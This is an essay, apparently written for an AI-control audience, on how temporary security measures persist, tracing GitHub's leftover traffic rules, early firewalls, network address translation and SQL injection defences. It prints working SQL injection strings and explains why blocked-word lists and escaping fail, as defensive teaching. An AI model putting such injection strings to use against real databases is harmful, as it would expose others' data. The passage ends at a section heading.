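# How temporary security measures become permanent, and what that means for AI control

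## What a security stopgap is and how it can become permanent

In computer security, a stopgap is a protection that reduces the harm from a flaw without removing the flaw. Suppose an intruder can take control of a machine by sending a program a file name longer than its programmers expected. As a stopgap, an administrator can add a filter that rejects long names before they reach the program. The underlying fix is to change the program itself. The programmers can add the missing length check, or they can rewrite the program in a language that prevents overlong input from spilling into other parts of memory, which makes the whole class of flaw impossible. The filter may take an afternoon and the rewrite may take years, so it makes sense to begin with the filter. But some filters of this kind have stayed in place for decades while nobody repaired the software behind them.

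Developers of AI systems face a similar choice. They screen a model's inputs and outputs because they do not know how to make the model reliably resist manipulation. Researchers in AI control go further and design safeguards that should hold even if a model works against its developers. Such measures may give people time to find better ones, but may also remove the pressure to look. Software engineers have faced this uncertainty for much longer.

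### GitHub's leftover traffic rules

GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose*, a post from January 2026, describes a small example. People had complained on social media that GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software code, turned them away with the message "too many requests" when they had only followed a link from another app or looked at a few pages. GitHub's engineers traced the refusals to rules they had added during earlier attacks and never removed.

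The rules combined two tests. One compared a request's fingerprint, meaning its technical traits, with those of traffic that had been abusive at the time of the attack. The other checked conditions specific to how GitHub's platform works, which GitHub calls business logic. The rules blocked every request that failed both tests, but only 0.5 to 0.9% of requests with a suspicious fingerprint also failed the business-logic test. In the hour before the clean-up, the rules wrongly blocked about 3 or 4 of every 100,000 requests across all traffic. A fault that small is easy for a platform's operator to miss, and GitHub learned of it from its users.

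Finding the source took some work because a request to GitHub passes through several layers of infrastructure, each with its own logs in its own format. During an attack, engineers add a block at whichever layer suits the abuse and is quickest to change. The investigators started with the times users had reported, found those requests in the logs at the edge of the network, and followed them to the application layer, where the refusals showed up. Only then did they work out which rules had matched. *GitHub Reworks Layered Defenses after Legacy Protections Block Legitimate Traffic* (InfoQ, 2026), a trade-press report on the case, describes comparable chains of checks at the hosting company Vercel and in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Layers make a service more resilient, but they also make it more likely that a protection will outlast the circumstances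 it was added for.

GitHub's engineers compared what each rule was blocking with what it had been meant to block, deleted the rules that no longer served their purpose, and kept those aimed at continuing threats. They thought each rule had been necessary when it was added, and blamed the problem on a lack of consistent expiry dates, post-incident reviews, and monitoring of side effects. Until then, a rule could stay in place simply because nobody had argued for removing it. The engineers announced that emergency mitigations would now be temporary by default, and that making one permanent would require a deliberate, documented decision.

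Nothing at GitHub seems to have depended on the useless rules. They stayed because nobody had reviewed them, and they were removed after somebody did. Entrenchment is a stronger condition than persistence: a stopgap stays because rules, products, habits or other systems have come to depend on it, so a review is not enough to remove it. Crowding out means that the underlying fix comes later, or less often, because the stopgap exists. GitHub did not report that its rules had delayed a better fix. Anyone can establish persistence by checking whether the stopgap is still there, but crowding out is a claim about what would have happened without it. A filter that has run for twenty-five years does not prove crowding out, because the fix may have been unknown or unaffordable all along.

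A stopgap isn't defective just because it is old, either. Defence in depth means deliberately keeping several protections so that if one fails, others still work. The programmers could repair the program and keep the file-name filter to guard against similar flaws, and few security engineers would object. But if the program hasn't been repaired, the filter may be the only protection, even if its owner calls it defence in depth.

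### Asking for an exit in advance

An exit condition is a stated event or measurement after which the owner of a stopgap will remove or replace it. Internet engineers were asking for something similar long before GitHub did, in a case that concerned addresses more than security. By 2002 many computers were behind network address translation, which lets a household or office share one public Internet address. A computer on such a network can't read the public address from its own settings, so programmers had begun having it query an outside server for the address.

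Daigle (2002) wrote *IAB Considerations for UNilateral Self-Address Fixing (UNSAF) Across Network Address Translation* for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that oversees the design of the Internet's protocols. Daigle accepted these workarounds only as transitional and listed what any proposal for one must contain. The proposer had to name a specific, limited problem, because people who stretch a short-term fix to cover other problems come to depend on it for longer. An early IAB draft was blunter, with the wording "short term fixes usually aren't". The proposer also had to describe an exit strategy. Daigle thought the better short-term fixes were those that fall out of use naturally as the proper technology spreads, so nobody has to switch them off. Finally, the proposer had to discuss how the workaround might make systems more brittle, take account of the practical problems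 that existing devices already caused, and help find the lasting solution.

The Board could ask for an exit strategy, but the people who wrote one could not always carry it out, because a stopgap that depends on another stopgap can last as long as the other does. In a later draft at the IETF, the body that develops Internet standards, engineers pointed out that the workarounds exist because of address translation, so a plan to retire a workaround often needs a plan to retire the translation too.

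### What keeps a stopgap in place

Dependent systems are one of several reasons a stopgap stays in place. A more ordinary reason is that the stopgap relieves the immediate problem. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from outside computing. *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) analysed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The nurses ran into 166 problems, such as missing supplies, missing information and broken equipment. In 93% of these cases, they did only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. One night nurse who had run out of clean linen took some from another unit. Seven of the nine nurses who discussed such improvising in interviews found it gratifying.

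Only 7% of the nurses' responses addressed the cause, even counting those that simply drew attention to the problem. Each nurse lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to the failures, yet the person responsible for the linen rarely heard that there was a shortage. Tucker and Edmondson had no comparison group of nurses who were unable to improvise, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the problems the hospitals would otherwise have solved. The study does show one way crowding out could happen: a patch that works removes the complaint that might have prompted a repair.

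Patching also uses up time needed for repair. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, built a model of this from more than a dozen case studies of companies. A manager whose team falls short of its target can push people to work harder, which helps at once, or let them improve the process, which in complicated work may take years to show results. Managers under pressure choose the first, and their staff free up hours by skipping maintenance and improvement. Output rises for a while because machines and procedures take time to decay. Once they decay, the shortfall is larger than before, so the manager pushes again, and the temporary effort becomes routine. The companies made cars, chemicals and semiconductors, among other things, so applying the model to a security team that spends its week tuning filters is an inference, though a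 small one, because such a team also has a fixed number of hours.

Ownership also matters. A network team may run the filter while programmers elsewhere own the flaw, and customers may lose their data if both fail. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, argue that systems are especially prone to failure when the people who guard them do not suffer the consequences of failure, and their example is bank fraud. American banks generally had to refund a customer who disputed a card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could mostly insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff knew that nobody would take a complaint seriously and grew careless. *The Threat*, by Anderson, describes the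 general problem as one in which Alice guards a system and Bob bears the losses when it fails.

Suppliers have their own reasons to leave a stopgap in place. Anderson and Moore observe that buyers cannot easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they will not pay extra for security, and the maker has little to gain from slow and careful repair. Other companies make money from the flaws that remain. At the time of Anderson and Moore's review, two organisations openly bought reports of previously unknown flaws and passed each one to the software's maker and to their own customers at the same moment, so that the customers could update their firewalls before everybody else. This service is useful, but it depends on a steady supply of unrepaired flaws, so the people who run it could prefer better filters to better programs without acting in bad faith.

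A mandate can then make the stopgap compulsory. An auditor can quickly see whether a device is present and switched on, but can hardly certify that a program has no flaws. The writers of a security standard therefore have a practical reason to ask for the device, as happened with web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block those that look like attacks. After that, the owner pays for the stopgap whether or not the original flaw still exists.

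Stopgaps also persist because people are afraid to remove them. GitHub's engineers had to work out what each rule was for before they dared delete it, and some of the rules turned out to be guarding against live threats. Engineers also risk more by removing a filter than by keeping it, because removing one that is still needed causes an incident, while leaving a useless one running causes, at worst, some puzzled complaints from strangers. Removing a stopgap gets harder with time, as the people who remember the original attack move on.

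### Path dependence

Economists call this kind of stickiness path dependence, in which an outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present conditions. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the layout to an inventor's efforts to stop the type bars of an early typewriter from jamming. By the 1890s better mechanisms had removed that reason, but the layout was becoming universal because touch-typists had learned on it. Employers bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. David named three causes of this persistence: parts that must fit one another, costs that fall as more people join, and investments that are hard to undo.

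*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) illustrates lock-in with two technologies. Technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Technology B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each would be worth 13 after thirty adoptions, but after ninety B would be worth 31 and A only 19. Every newcomer picks A because it is worth more at the time, so B never reaches thirty users. A stopgap usually resembles A because it is useful immediately, while a new way of writing software resembles B.

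Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrow definition of path dependence that suits stopgaps well, in which each step down a path makes it harder to leave. Following Arthur, he lists four reasons this happens. For a company's firewall, these are the money already spent setting it up, the skill its staff have gained in running it, the other systems that have since been adapted to it, and the expectation that everyone else will keep theirs.

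The economic historian Douglas Puffert recounts how two serious critics of the theory, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, attacked both the keyboard story and the model behind it. They found the tests that favoured the rival Dvorak keyboard dubious and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6% at most. They also argued that people with foresight do not stay stuck, because whoever owns technique B can sell it below cost to the first users and recover the money later. Pierson replies that this may work in markets for products, but nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for one. His reply applies fairly well to stopgaps, perhaps with extra force, because a filter is normally a product with a company behind it, while repairing one's own code often has no seller who could discount it for the first users.

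Even so, the critics are right that being stuck with an arrangement doesn't necessarily make people worse off. David himself argued in a later paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. An old stopgap that is hard to replace may still be the best option available.

### An illustrative calculation

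Some invented figures show when that is so. They describe no real system. Suppose a flaw, if nobody protects it, causes losses of L = 100 a year. A stopgap blocks a share b of those losses and costs c = 5 a year to run. An underlying fix costs 30 a year, with the one-off expense spread over its lifetime, and removes the loss completely. An owner who relies on the stopgap alone pays for the attacks that get through plus the upkeep:

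(1 − b)L + c

If the stopgap blocks 80% of the losses, the owner bears 20 in remaining losses plus 5 for the stopgap itself, or 25 a year. The fix costs 30, so keeping the stopgap is rational. The stopgap still crowds out the fix, because an owner without one would face losses of 100 and would buy the fix at once. Crowding out can therefore be sensible, and showing that a particular stopgap displaced a fix is not enough to make a case against it.

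Attackers then adapt, and b falls to 0.6. The stopgap now costs its owner 40 + 5 = 45 a year, and the fix would save 15. The fix becomes cheaper once b drops below 0.75, but the owner doesn't automatically learn the new value of b. A filter's logs record the attacks it stopped, while the attacks it missed may come to light late or never. An owner who did the calculation correctly once can therefore keep acting on it for years, and will miss the saving unless somebody measures b again and acts on the result.

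If the owner bears only half of the remaining loss and customers bear the other half, the tipping point falls from b = 0.75 to b = 0.5. At b = 0.6, the owner pays 20 for its share of the loss and 5 for the stopgap. That total of 25 is the same as when the stopgap was working well, and the owner leaves the flaw unfixed, although the owner and customers together pay 45. When b is between 0.5 and 0.75, the fix would save money for the owner and customers combined but not for the owner, who decides whether to buy it. Measuring b more often would not change that decision.

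Requiring owners to keep a stopgap running can discourage them from buying a fix, because they must keep paying for upkeep. If the owner again bears the whole loss and b is 0.72, the stopgap costs 28 in remaining losses and 5 in upkeep, or 33 in total. An owner who can switch the stopgap off after buying the fix for 30 saves the full 33 and comes out 3 ahead. If a regulator requires the stopgap to keep running, the fix saves only 28, so the owner does not buy it. This happens only in the narrow range of b from 0.70 to 0.75, which would widen if upkeep cost more.

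The mandate looks better if the fix is imperfect, as most are. If the fix removes only 90 of the 100 and b is 0.6, the stopgap alone costs 45 a year, the fix alone 40, and the two together 30 + 4 + 5 = 39. Defence in depth is then the cheapest choice by a small margin, so a rule that keeps the filter running does no harm.

### Five questions for each case

For real protections nobody has a reliable value for b, and often not for L either. The historical record can still answer, at least in part, five plainer questions:

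1. Was the measure presented as temporary or as a substitute? An owner who promised to remove a filter and did not is in a different position from one who never meant to repair the program.
2. Was a better fix available, and at what cost? If there was none, the stopgap had nothing to crowd out.
3. What keeps the measure in place? Neglect, as at GitHub, yields to an afternoon's review. A mandate or a dependent system does not.
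4. Is there evidence that it delayed the fix? The age of the measure does not count. A comparison between organisations with and without it would, and so would a record of someone turning down the repair because the filter was enough.
5. Who measures it and may remove it? These may be different people, or nobody.

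## 1988 to 2003: firewalls stand in for secure computers

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, began breaking into computers across the Internet, which then mainly linked universities and research laboratories. It exploited two common programs, sendmail, which delivers email, and fingerd, which answers queries about a machine's users. In *The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway*, Cheswick (1990) explained why the worm never reached the internal network of AT&T, the American telephone company.

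AT&T's only official link to the Internet ran through one machine, which Cheswick's colleague Dave Presotto had set up as a gateway. Presotto had stopped it from forwarding packets, the small units of data sent across a network, so a program on the gateway had to relay all traffic in or out. He had also limited the gateway's connections into the company to four services and replaced sendmail, which he considered too complicated and dangerous. The team had also removed the finger server, so the worm had nothing on the gateway to exploit.

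AT&T also had a second, unguarded link to the outside. Only a few machines at the other end could find it, and their operators shut them down before the worm could cross. "We got lucky," Cheswick wrote. If the worm had taken over the main gateway, it could have reached the machines inside through connections the gateway permitted. Cheswick called the arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center". A scan of 1,300 machines at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, found more than 300 with at least one known security hole. The gateway had kept attackers away from the machines inside, so their security had not been tested.

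AT&T's engineers responded mostly by improving the gateway that protected the company's internal machines. Cheswick's new gateway had two machines. The outer one held no secrets and was designed on the assumption that an intruder might take complete control of it. It could reach the company only through the inner machine, which relayed mail, kept logs, and connected users who passed a test. For the test, the inner machine sent a random number, which the user typed into a pocket device that used a secret key to compute the right answer. Cheswick also kept scanning the internal machines and pestering their administrators about holes. But the inner machine delivered mail only to machines whose mail software the engineers trusted, and in 1990 there were few of these because most of AT&T's internal machines still ran sendmail.

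Steven Bellovin, who worked with Cheswick at AT&T, later told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Steve Bellovin*, that the worm spread because so many machines ran the same software and nothing filtered the traffic between them. No single company could do much about the shared software, but any company could add a filter to its own connection.

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a large computer maker, turned the firewall that Brian Reid and other engineers had built for its own network into a product, and delivered the first copy to a chemical company on 13 June 1991. Avolio, in *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years*, calls it probably the first commercial firewall of its type. There is no agreement on who invented the firewall. Dark Reading's *Who Invented the Firewall?* lists many candidates, at least three of whom decline the credit. Outsiders could contact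 only one machine in DEC's product, Gatekeeper, which sat in front of a filter called Gate and a hub for internal mail. The first competing product followed about six months later. In 1994 Check Point released a firewall that administrators could configure with icons and a mouse instead of by editing text files, and after that installing a firewall took much less expertise.

### How the filters work

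Every packet has a header that gives the addresses of the sending and receiving machines and a port number at each end. The port number identifies the program that should handle the data. By convention, port 25 is for mail and port 443 is for encrypted web traffic. A packet filter checks the header against a list of rules in order, and the first matching rule determines whether the packet goes through. *Network Firewalls*, a survey by Ingham and Forrest, traces the use of packet filters for security to 1989. As Avolio pointed out in *Network Security* (1994), filtering routers became the most common kind of firewall mainly because they were cheap, since a company needed a router anyway to join its network to another.

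These five rules come from a longer example in Bellovin's lecture *Firewalls* (2020):

| Rule | Action | From | To | Port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block | A known spammer | Mail gateway | 25 |
| 2 | Pass | Anyone | Mail gateway | 25 |
| 3 | Pass | Anyone | Public web server | 443 |
| 4 | Pass | Partner company | Shared web server | 443 |
| 5 | Block | Anyone | Anywhere | Any |

Suppose an engineer at the partner company opens a page on the shared web server. Rules 1 and 2 don't match the engineer's first packet, because it isn't going to the mail gateway. Rule 3 has the right port but the wrong server. Rule 4 matches in every column, so the filter passes the packet and never gets to rule 5. If a stranger sent the same packet, only rule 5 would match and the filter would drop it. The order of the rules matters. If an administrator swapped rules 1 and 2, the spammer's mail would get in,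 because rule 2 admits everyone.

Such a list is easy to get wrong. Bellovin's full example has eleven rules, including one meant to let employees visit outside websites. That rule passes traffic from any machine to port 443 on any other, and it comes before the partner rule. Read literally, it lets anyone reach the shared server, unless the firewall also checks which way a packet is travelling. In 1992 a critic cited by Ingham and Forrest compared the languages for writing filter rules to assembly language, the laborious notation closest to a processor's own instructions.

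Replies are also hard to filter. When an employee opens an outside website, the site's answers come back to whatever port the employee's computer chose, so a fixed rule can't specify the port in advance. Early filters relied on a marker in the header called the ACK flag. In TCP, the Internet's standard method for two-way connections, every packet carries this flag except the one that opens the connection. A filter could admit inbound packets with the flag and block those without it, which let replies in and kept outsiders from opening connections. But the sender sets the flag, so an attacker could put it on unsolicited packets and map the inside of a network as if the firewall did not exist.

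A stateful filter prevents this by remembering connections. When the employee's computer sends an opening packet, the filter records the addresses and ports in a table. It then admits inbound packets only if they belong to a connection in the table, and deletes the entry when the connection closes. Some traffic, such as the lookup that turns a website's name into an address, uses no connection, so the filter allows a reply for a short time after the request.

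With an application proxy, the outside machine connects to the proxy, which makes its own connection to the inside and forwards no packets between the two. In *A Toolkit and Methods for Internet Firewalls*, Ranum and Avolio (1994) described a set of proxies that their employer, the security company Trusted Information Systems, gave away as source code. Their mail proxy, smap, had about 700 lines. It only accepted each message and wrote it to disk, in a directory that smap could not leave. A second program then passed the message to sendmail, a 20,000-line program that outsiders could no longer contact directly.

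A proxy can apply finer rules than a packet filter because it interprets the commands of the service it relays. Ranum and Avolio's file-transfer proxy could let employees fetch files from outside but stop anyone from sending files out. But somebody has to write a new proxy for each new service, and a proxy can still relay harmful content. A message written to exploit a flaw in an internal mail program would pass through smap intact. An administrator could try to recognise such messages by their known features, but Ranum and Avolio expected this to become an arms race in which the administrator could only react.

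### A network response to a host security problem

Bellovin gave the clearest explanation of why anyone needed firewalls in a 1994 talk, and he reused the slides word for word in his later lecture. He argued that most software has bugs, so most software that has to be secure has security bugs. A firewall has fewer bugs than the computers behind it because it runs much less code, and a company can put a professional in charge of it. Bellovin concluded that firewalls "are a network response to a host security problem", where a host is any computer on the network. He blamed the problem on the state of software engineering, since engineers did not know how to produce software that was secure, correct and easy to administer. Better network protocols would not remove the need for firewalls, because even the best cryptography cannot protect a program that mishandles the data it receives.

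If Bellovin was right, no complete fix existed in 1994 for the firewall to displace. But companies could already make smaller fixes by installing the manufacturer's patches, choosing better passwords and turning off unsafe services. An argument on Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion groups, shows why many did not.

In *ping works, but ftp/telnet get "no route to host"*, Bixby (1992) asked why he could detect a distant machine but not log in to it or fetch files. John Ioannidis of Columbia University replied that the site had a firewall because its owners were "too lazy to beef up their host security". Vernon Schryver, writing from the workstation maker Silicon Graphics, objected that many companies had "thousands of machines on corporate networks with minimum internal, inter-machine security". Firewalls let their employees work without fussing over passwords and copy files between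 machines with a convenient but unsafe command. Schryver compared a firewall to a guard at the front desk, and said he would not want to work for one of the companies that also had guards patrolling the halls.

Steve Dyer had disliked firewalls until an intruder got into the Sun workstations of a research group he was helping and destroyed some of its work. He wrote that a typical researcher took a computer out of its box and plugged it into the wall, and couldn't be expected to fetch the 30 latest patches and find out whether the eighth conflicted with the first. Bellovin joined in, writing that he didn't want to run a firewall but had no choice. He might be able to keep his own machine secure, but he knew he could not secure the tens of thousands on AT&T's internal networks.

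Schryver came close to admitting that the firewall crowded out internal security, because he said outright that it spared his colleagues work on it. We can't tell from his message what they would have done without a firewall. Marcus Ranum, then at DEC, wrote in the same thread that many companies would not have been on the Internet at all without a decent firewall, and in *A Network Firewall* (1992) he called it unacceptable to connect a corporate network without one. Without firewalls, those companies may have simply stayed offline, with their machines as weak as before. Ingham and Forrest later observed that many organisations consciously decided not to secure the machines inside their firewalls, because securing every user's machine was expensive and never finished. But nobody seems to have compared similar companies with and without firewalls.

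Schuba and Spafford's *A Reference Model for Firewall Technology* (1997) sets out both sides of the debate over firewalls. Critics feared that a firewall would give its owners a false sense of security and make them careless about the machines behind it. Schuba and Spafford compared this to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that led army leaders to neglect other defences and that the German army went around. A firewall could not stop a malicious employee, or an intruder who came in through a modem on somebody's desk. Designers had also been adding defences in response to successful attacks, so there was little reason to expect firewalls to stop new ones.

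Defenders replied that firewalls were more than a retrofit for badly designed systems. A firewall gave an organisation one place to apply its security policy and record what crossed its boundary, which would be useful even if every computer inside were secure. It also protected the network itself, including against some attempts to overwhelm it with traffic, and no individual computer could do that.

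The defenders were right that central control has a value of its own, but Schuba and Spafford also noted that organisations often installed firewalls without a well-defined policy to enforce. Few of those that had a policy checked the firewall's settings against it. Such a firewall gives its owner little of the promised central control and mainly keeps strangers away from weak machines.

### Three conditions and how they failed

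In the later lecture, Bellovin listed three conditions for an effective firewall. It must sit at a chokepoint, the machines inside must generally share one security policy, and everyone inside must be trustworthy while everyone outside is not. He thought none of these still held for a large organisation.

Cheswick and Bellovin's 1994 textbook, as quoted by Elon University, made the chokepoint part of the definition of a firewall by requiring all traffic in either direction to pass through it. AT&T had not met that requirement in 1988 because of its forgotten second link. In 1994 laptops were still rare and few companies had links to one another over the Internet, but both became common. An employee could connect a laptop directly to the Internet at a hotel and then bring it back to the office, and a large company might have hundreds or thousands of links that bypassed its firewall. By 2003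 Cheswick was chief scientist of Lumeta, which, according to InformIT, mapped its clients' networks and found "perimeter leaks".

The second condition failed as the machines inside the firewall became more varied. Partners in a joint venture need to reach one shared server and nothing else, as in rule 4 above. Researchers want more freedom than a group preparing the next product. Each exception makes the rules longer and harder to check. Bellovin suggested giving such groups separate firewalls, but somebody then has to coordinate them.

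Infected machines broke the third condition, and the more machines a network had, the more likely it was that at least one was infected. Suppose, for illustration, that each machine has a one in a thousand chance of being infected on a given day, independently of the others. A department with 20 machines would have no infected machines on 98% of days (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98). A company with 10,000 machines would have none on about one day in 22,000. Real infections spread from machine to machine, so they are not independent and these exact figures mean little, but a large company cannot sensibly assume that everything behind its firewall is safe. Advocates of what is now called zero trust later started from that point.

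The same reasoning explains why Bellovin did not want to abolish firewalls. The three conditions can still hold for a small department or for a firewall on a single machine, and a simple filter can guard a networked printer that cannot protect itself. He had more doubts about large commercial products. His 1994 case for firewalls relied partly on their having little code, which was no longer true by the time of the later lecture. He saw no reason why a firewall should be better at spotting malicious web traffic than the web server it protected. The 1994 textbook also required a firewall to be immune to penetration, but attackers later broke into firewalls repeatedly. Cheswick told Higgins, in *Internet 'Skinny-Dipping'*, that he had given up the firewall in his own work and relied on the security of his machines, although he thought firewalls still had a role.

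### Whether the builders called it temporary

Some early writers on firewalls briefly described them as temporary. Near the end of their June 1994 paper, Ranum and Avolio called firewalls "a stop-gap measure", needed because developers offered so many services with poor security or none. They wrote that perhaps the most important lesson of firewalls was that applications needed strong authentication and well-designed protocols. They did not say what would have to happen before an owner could remove the firewall. Cheswick's 1990 paper and Bellovin's 1994 slides do not describe the firewall as temporary. Avolio wrote in a January 1994 article that making every desktop computer completely secure would be the ultimate protection but "isn't practical".

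A few years later Avolio quoted the stopgap sentence and called it "erroneous". He argued that firewalls would not go away because organisations would always need to control who may connect to what. Avolio was by then an independent consultant who advised on firewalls, so he had an interest in their future, but his argument doesn't depend on that. He was writing about access control, whereas the 1994 sentence was about insecure services, which developers could in principle repair. Because a firewall both protects insecure services and controls access, its owner can cite access control as a reason to keep it whether or not the machines behind it have been repaired.

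### Address translation, which came with a warning

Network address translation (NAT), which caused the address problem that the Internet Architecture Board took up in 2002, is a useful comparison because its designers explicitly called it a short-term measure. In the early 1990s, engineers feared that the Internet would run out of addresses. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol then in use, allows only about 4.3 billion, and others were already working on a successor with far more. *The IP Network Address Translator (NAT)* (Egevang and Francis, 1994) proposed that in the meantime many organisations could use the same addresses internally and translate them at the boundary with the Internet.

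In their example, a computer in network A has the private address 10.33.96.5 and wants to reach a computer in network B. It sends a packet to 198.76.28.4, a public address that belongs to B. On the way out, A's translator replaces the sender's private address with a public one, 198.76.29.7. When the packet arrives, B's translator replaces the destination with the receiving computer's private address, 10.81.13.22. The two translators do the reverse for the reply. Each translator keeps a table of paired addresses, and neither computer needs to change. Since only a small share of an organisation's computers communicate with the outside at any moment, a few public addresses can serve many computers.

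Egevang and Francis hoped NAT would provide temporary relief. They warned that it broke some applications, prevented some kinds of encryption and hid the identity of machines, which made abuse harder to trace. They wrote that these defects made it "inappropriate as a long term solution", and perhaps even as a short-term one. This warning was much clearer than any attached to the firewall, but it also lacked an exit condition. Larger addresses were on the way, but Egevang and Francis did not say how widely people would have to adopt them before networks should remove NAT.

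One company was selling the technique within months. Network Translation's *PIX White Paper 1994* (1994) advertised what was then the only NAT box on the market and recommended the technique for "a number of other network management problems" besides the shortage of addresses. Six years after the original memo, Hain observed in the IETF document *Architectural Implications of NAT* (2000) that use of NAT was becoming widespread "in spite of the prediction". Srisuresh and Egevang updated the original description in *Traditional IP Network Address Translator (Traditional NAT)* (January 2001). "Traditional" distinguished the basic technique from newer variants, but it is still a striking word for something that was supposed to be temporary. As in 1994, the advantage of NAT was that an owner could install a translator without changing any hosts or routers.

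By the time the Board demanded exit plans, NAT was already in homes and offices around the world. Daigle asked for a plan to retire the workarounds that programs used to discover their public address, but not NAT itself. Methods for getting traffic through a translator could also carry it past a firewall and expose internal machines without their owners' knowledge.

Thaler (2009), in *Exit Strategies for IPv6 UNSAF Mechanisms*, looked at what had become of the requirement seven years later. Translation between IPv4 and its successor, IPv6, had a fairly clear exit. Translators would fall out of use as IPv4-only machines disappeared, although Thaler could not say when. But other engineers were proposing permanent translation from one IPv6 address to another, to spare organisations from renumbering their machines and to keep directing traffic across the Internet manageable. IPv6 has no shortage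 of addresses, so these proposals would have kept translation in use after its original purpose had gone. Thaler proposed a reversible kind of translation instead, in which the machine learns its public address and programs need no workaround to find it.

IPv6 has since spread widely but slowly. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (Michaelson, 2026) reports that about half of Google's users reached it over IPv6 in April 2026, nearly 32 years after the NAT memo. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* reports that 60% of Brazilian users have IPv6 enabled. User counts can overstate the change. In December 2025, 77% of China's internet users were active on IPv6, but it carried only 34% of the country's network traffic, according to *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (Gong, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. IPv6's share of traffic was 71% on mobile networks and 32%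 on fixed ones.

NAT may have slowed the move to IPv6 by making the shortage of addresses bearable, but we cannot tell how much from the adoption figures. The move was always going to be difficult, because a network that adopts IPv6 gains little until others do the same, while one that installs NAT benefits at once. Without NAT, organisations might have moved sooner, or many might have gone without a connection while they waited.

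The shortage of IPv4 addresses has reappeared inside private networks. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* that large AI computing clusters can use up even the private IPv4 addresses that organisations reuse behind their translators. In November 2026 Google released a preview of clusters whose machines have only IPv6 addresses. Those machines must go through a translator to reach any service that still has only IPv4.

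## 1998 to 2012: cleaning user input instead of separating it from commands

A firewall has to let visitors reach a public website, so it also lets in whatever they type there. Many websites pass that text to a database. In the late 1990s hackers worked out that they could type part of a database command into a web form and the database would carry it out. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language programs use to send requests to most databases. Programmers who tried to prevent it often used input sanitization, which means altering or rejecting text so that it cannot act as a command. The alternative is to send the command and the text separately.

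*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, a 1998 article in the hacker magazine Phrack by the pseudonymous hacker rain.forest.puppy, described both the attack and the alternative. A colleague had already reported the problem to Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that there was no problem.

### How input becomes a command

The article's main example is a website that looks up phone numbers. With the names slightly changed, the program behind the site contains this request, with a gap for whatever the visitor types:

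`SELECT * FROM phones WHERE name='...'`

`SELECT *` asks for everything in the matching rows, and `WHERE` gives the condition for a match. A visitor who types Ada gets Ada's entry. Suppose the visitor types `Ada' SELECT * FROM birthdays --` instead. The program pastes this into the gap and sends the database the following:

`SELECT * FROM phones WHERE name='Ada' SELECT * FROM birthdays --'`

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the next words as a second command and fetches the table of birthdays as well. The two hyphens turn the rest of the line into a comment, so the database ignores the leftover quotation mark. Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5, the only database rain.forest.puppy had tested, accepted several commands on one line. The visitor needed no password because the website had already logged in to the database. A firewall between the website and the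 database would not have stopped this, because it had to let the site's ordinary requests through.

A programmer could handle this input in three ways:

| Method | What the database receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked-word list | Nothing, because the site rejects any input containing "SELECT" | The attack fails |
| Escaping | `SELECT * FROM phones WHERE name='Ada'' SELECT * FROM birthdays --'` | The database looks for a person with a very odd name |
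| Parameterised query | `SELECT * FROM phones WHERE name=?` and, separately, the visitor's text | The database looks for the same odd name |

All three stop this attack, but the blocked-word list is easy to get around. The visitor could type `Ada' OR 'a'='a`, which does not contain "SELECT". Since 'a' always equals 'a', every row meets the condition and the database returns the whole phone book. The programmer could add "OR" to the list, but the site would then reject a search for "Vicky or Victoria", and it already rejects searches for a company called Select Travel.

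Escaping means marking a special character so that the database treats it as ordinary text. In the table, the program has doubled the visitor's quotation mark, because a doubled mark in SQL stands for a quotation mark inside a name. Escaping lets both Select Travel and O'Brien through. But the programmer has to predict how the database will interpret the altered text, and can get this wrong in several ways.

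Doubling quotation marks doesn't protect searches by number. Programmers don't put quotation marks around numbers in SQL, so a visitor can type `5551212 SELECT * FROM birthdays`, which has no quotation mark to double. Microsoft's web server had a type of script that doubled quotation marks automatically, and rain.forest.puppy showed that it failed this way. Databases also differ in whether a backslash escapes the quotation mark after it. Some treat the backslash as an ordinary character, so the quotation mark still ends the text.

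Text encodings cause a subtler problem. In some encodings for Chinese, a character takes up two bytes, and the second can have the same value as a backslash. If a program adds backslashes without taking the encoding into account, the database may read an added backslash as the second half of a Chinese character, and the quotation mark after it can then end the name.

With a parameterised query, the programmer doesn't have to make any of these predictions. The database works out the structure of the command while the question mark is still a placeholder. It receives the visitor's text afterwards, as a value to compare with the names in the table. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that the database engine can never interpret this text as an instruction, whatever the visitor types.

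Parameters can stand for values such as text and numbers, but usually not for the name of a table. One script that came with Microsoft's web server in the 1990s let visitors name a new table. A programmer who needs that feature has to check the input against a set of permitted names. Some programming libraries only imitate parameterised queries. They escape the values and paste them into the command before sending it, so their developers have to predict how the database will interpret the result.

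### PHP's magic quotes

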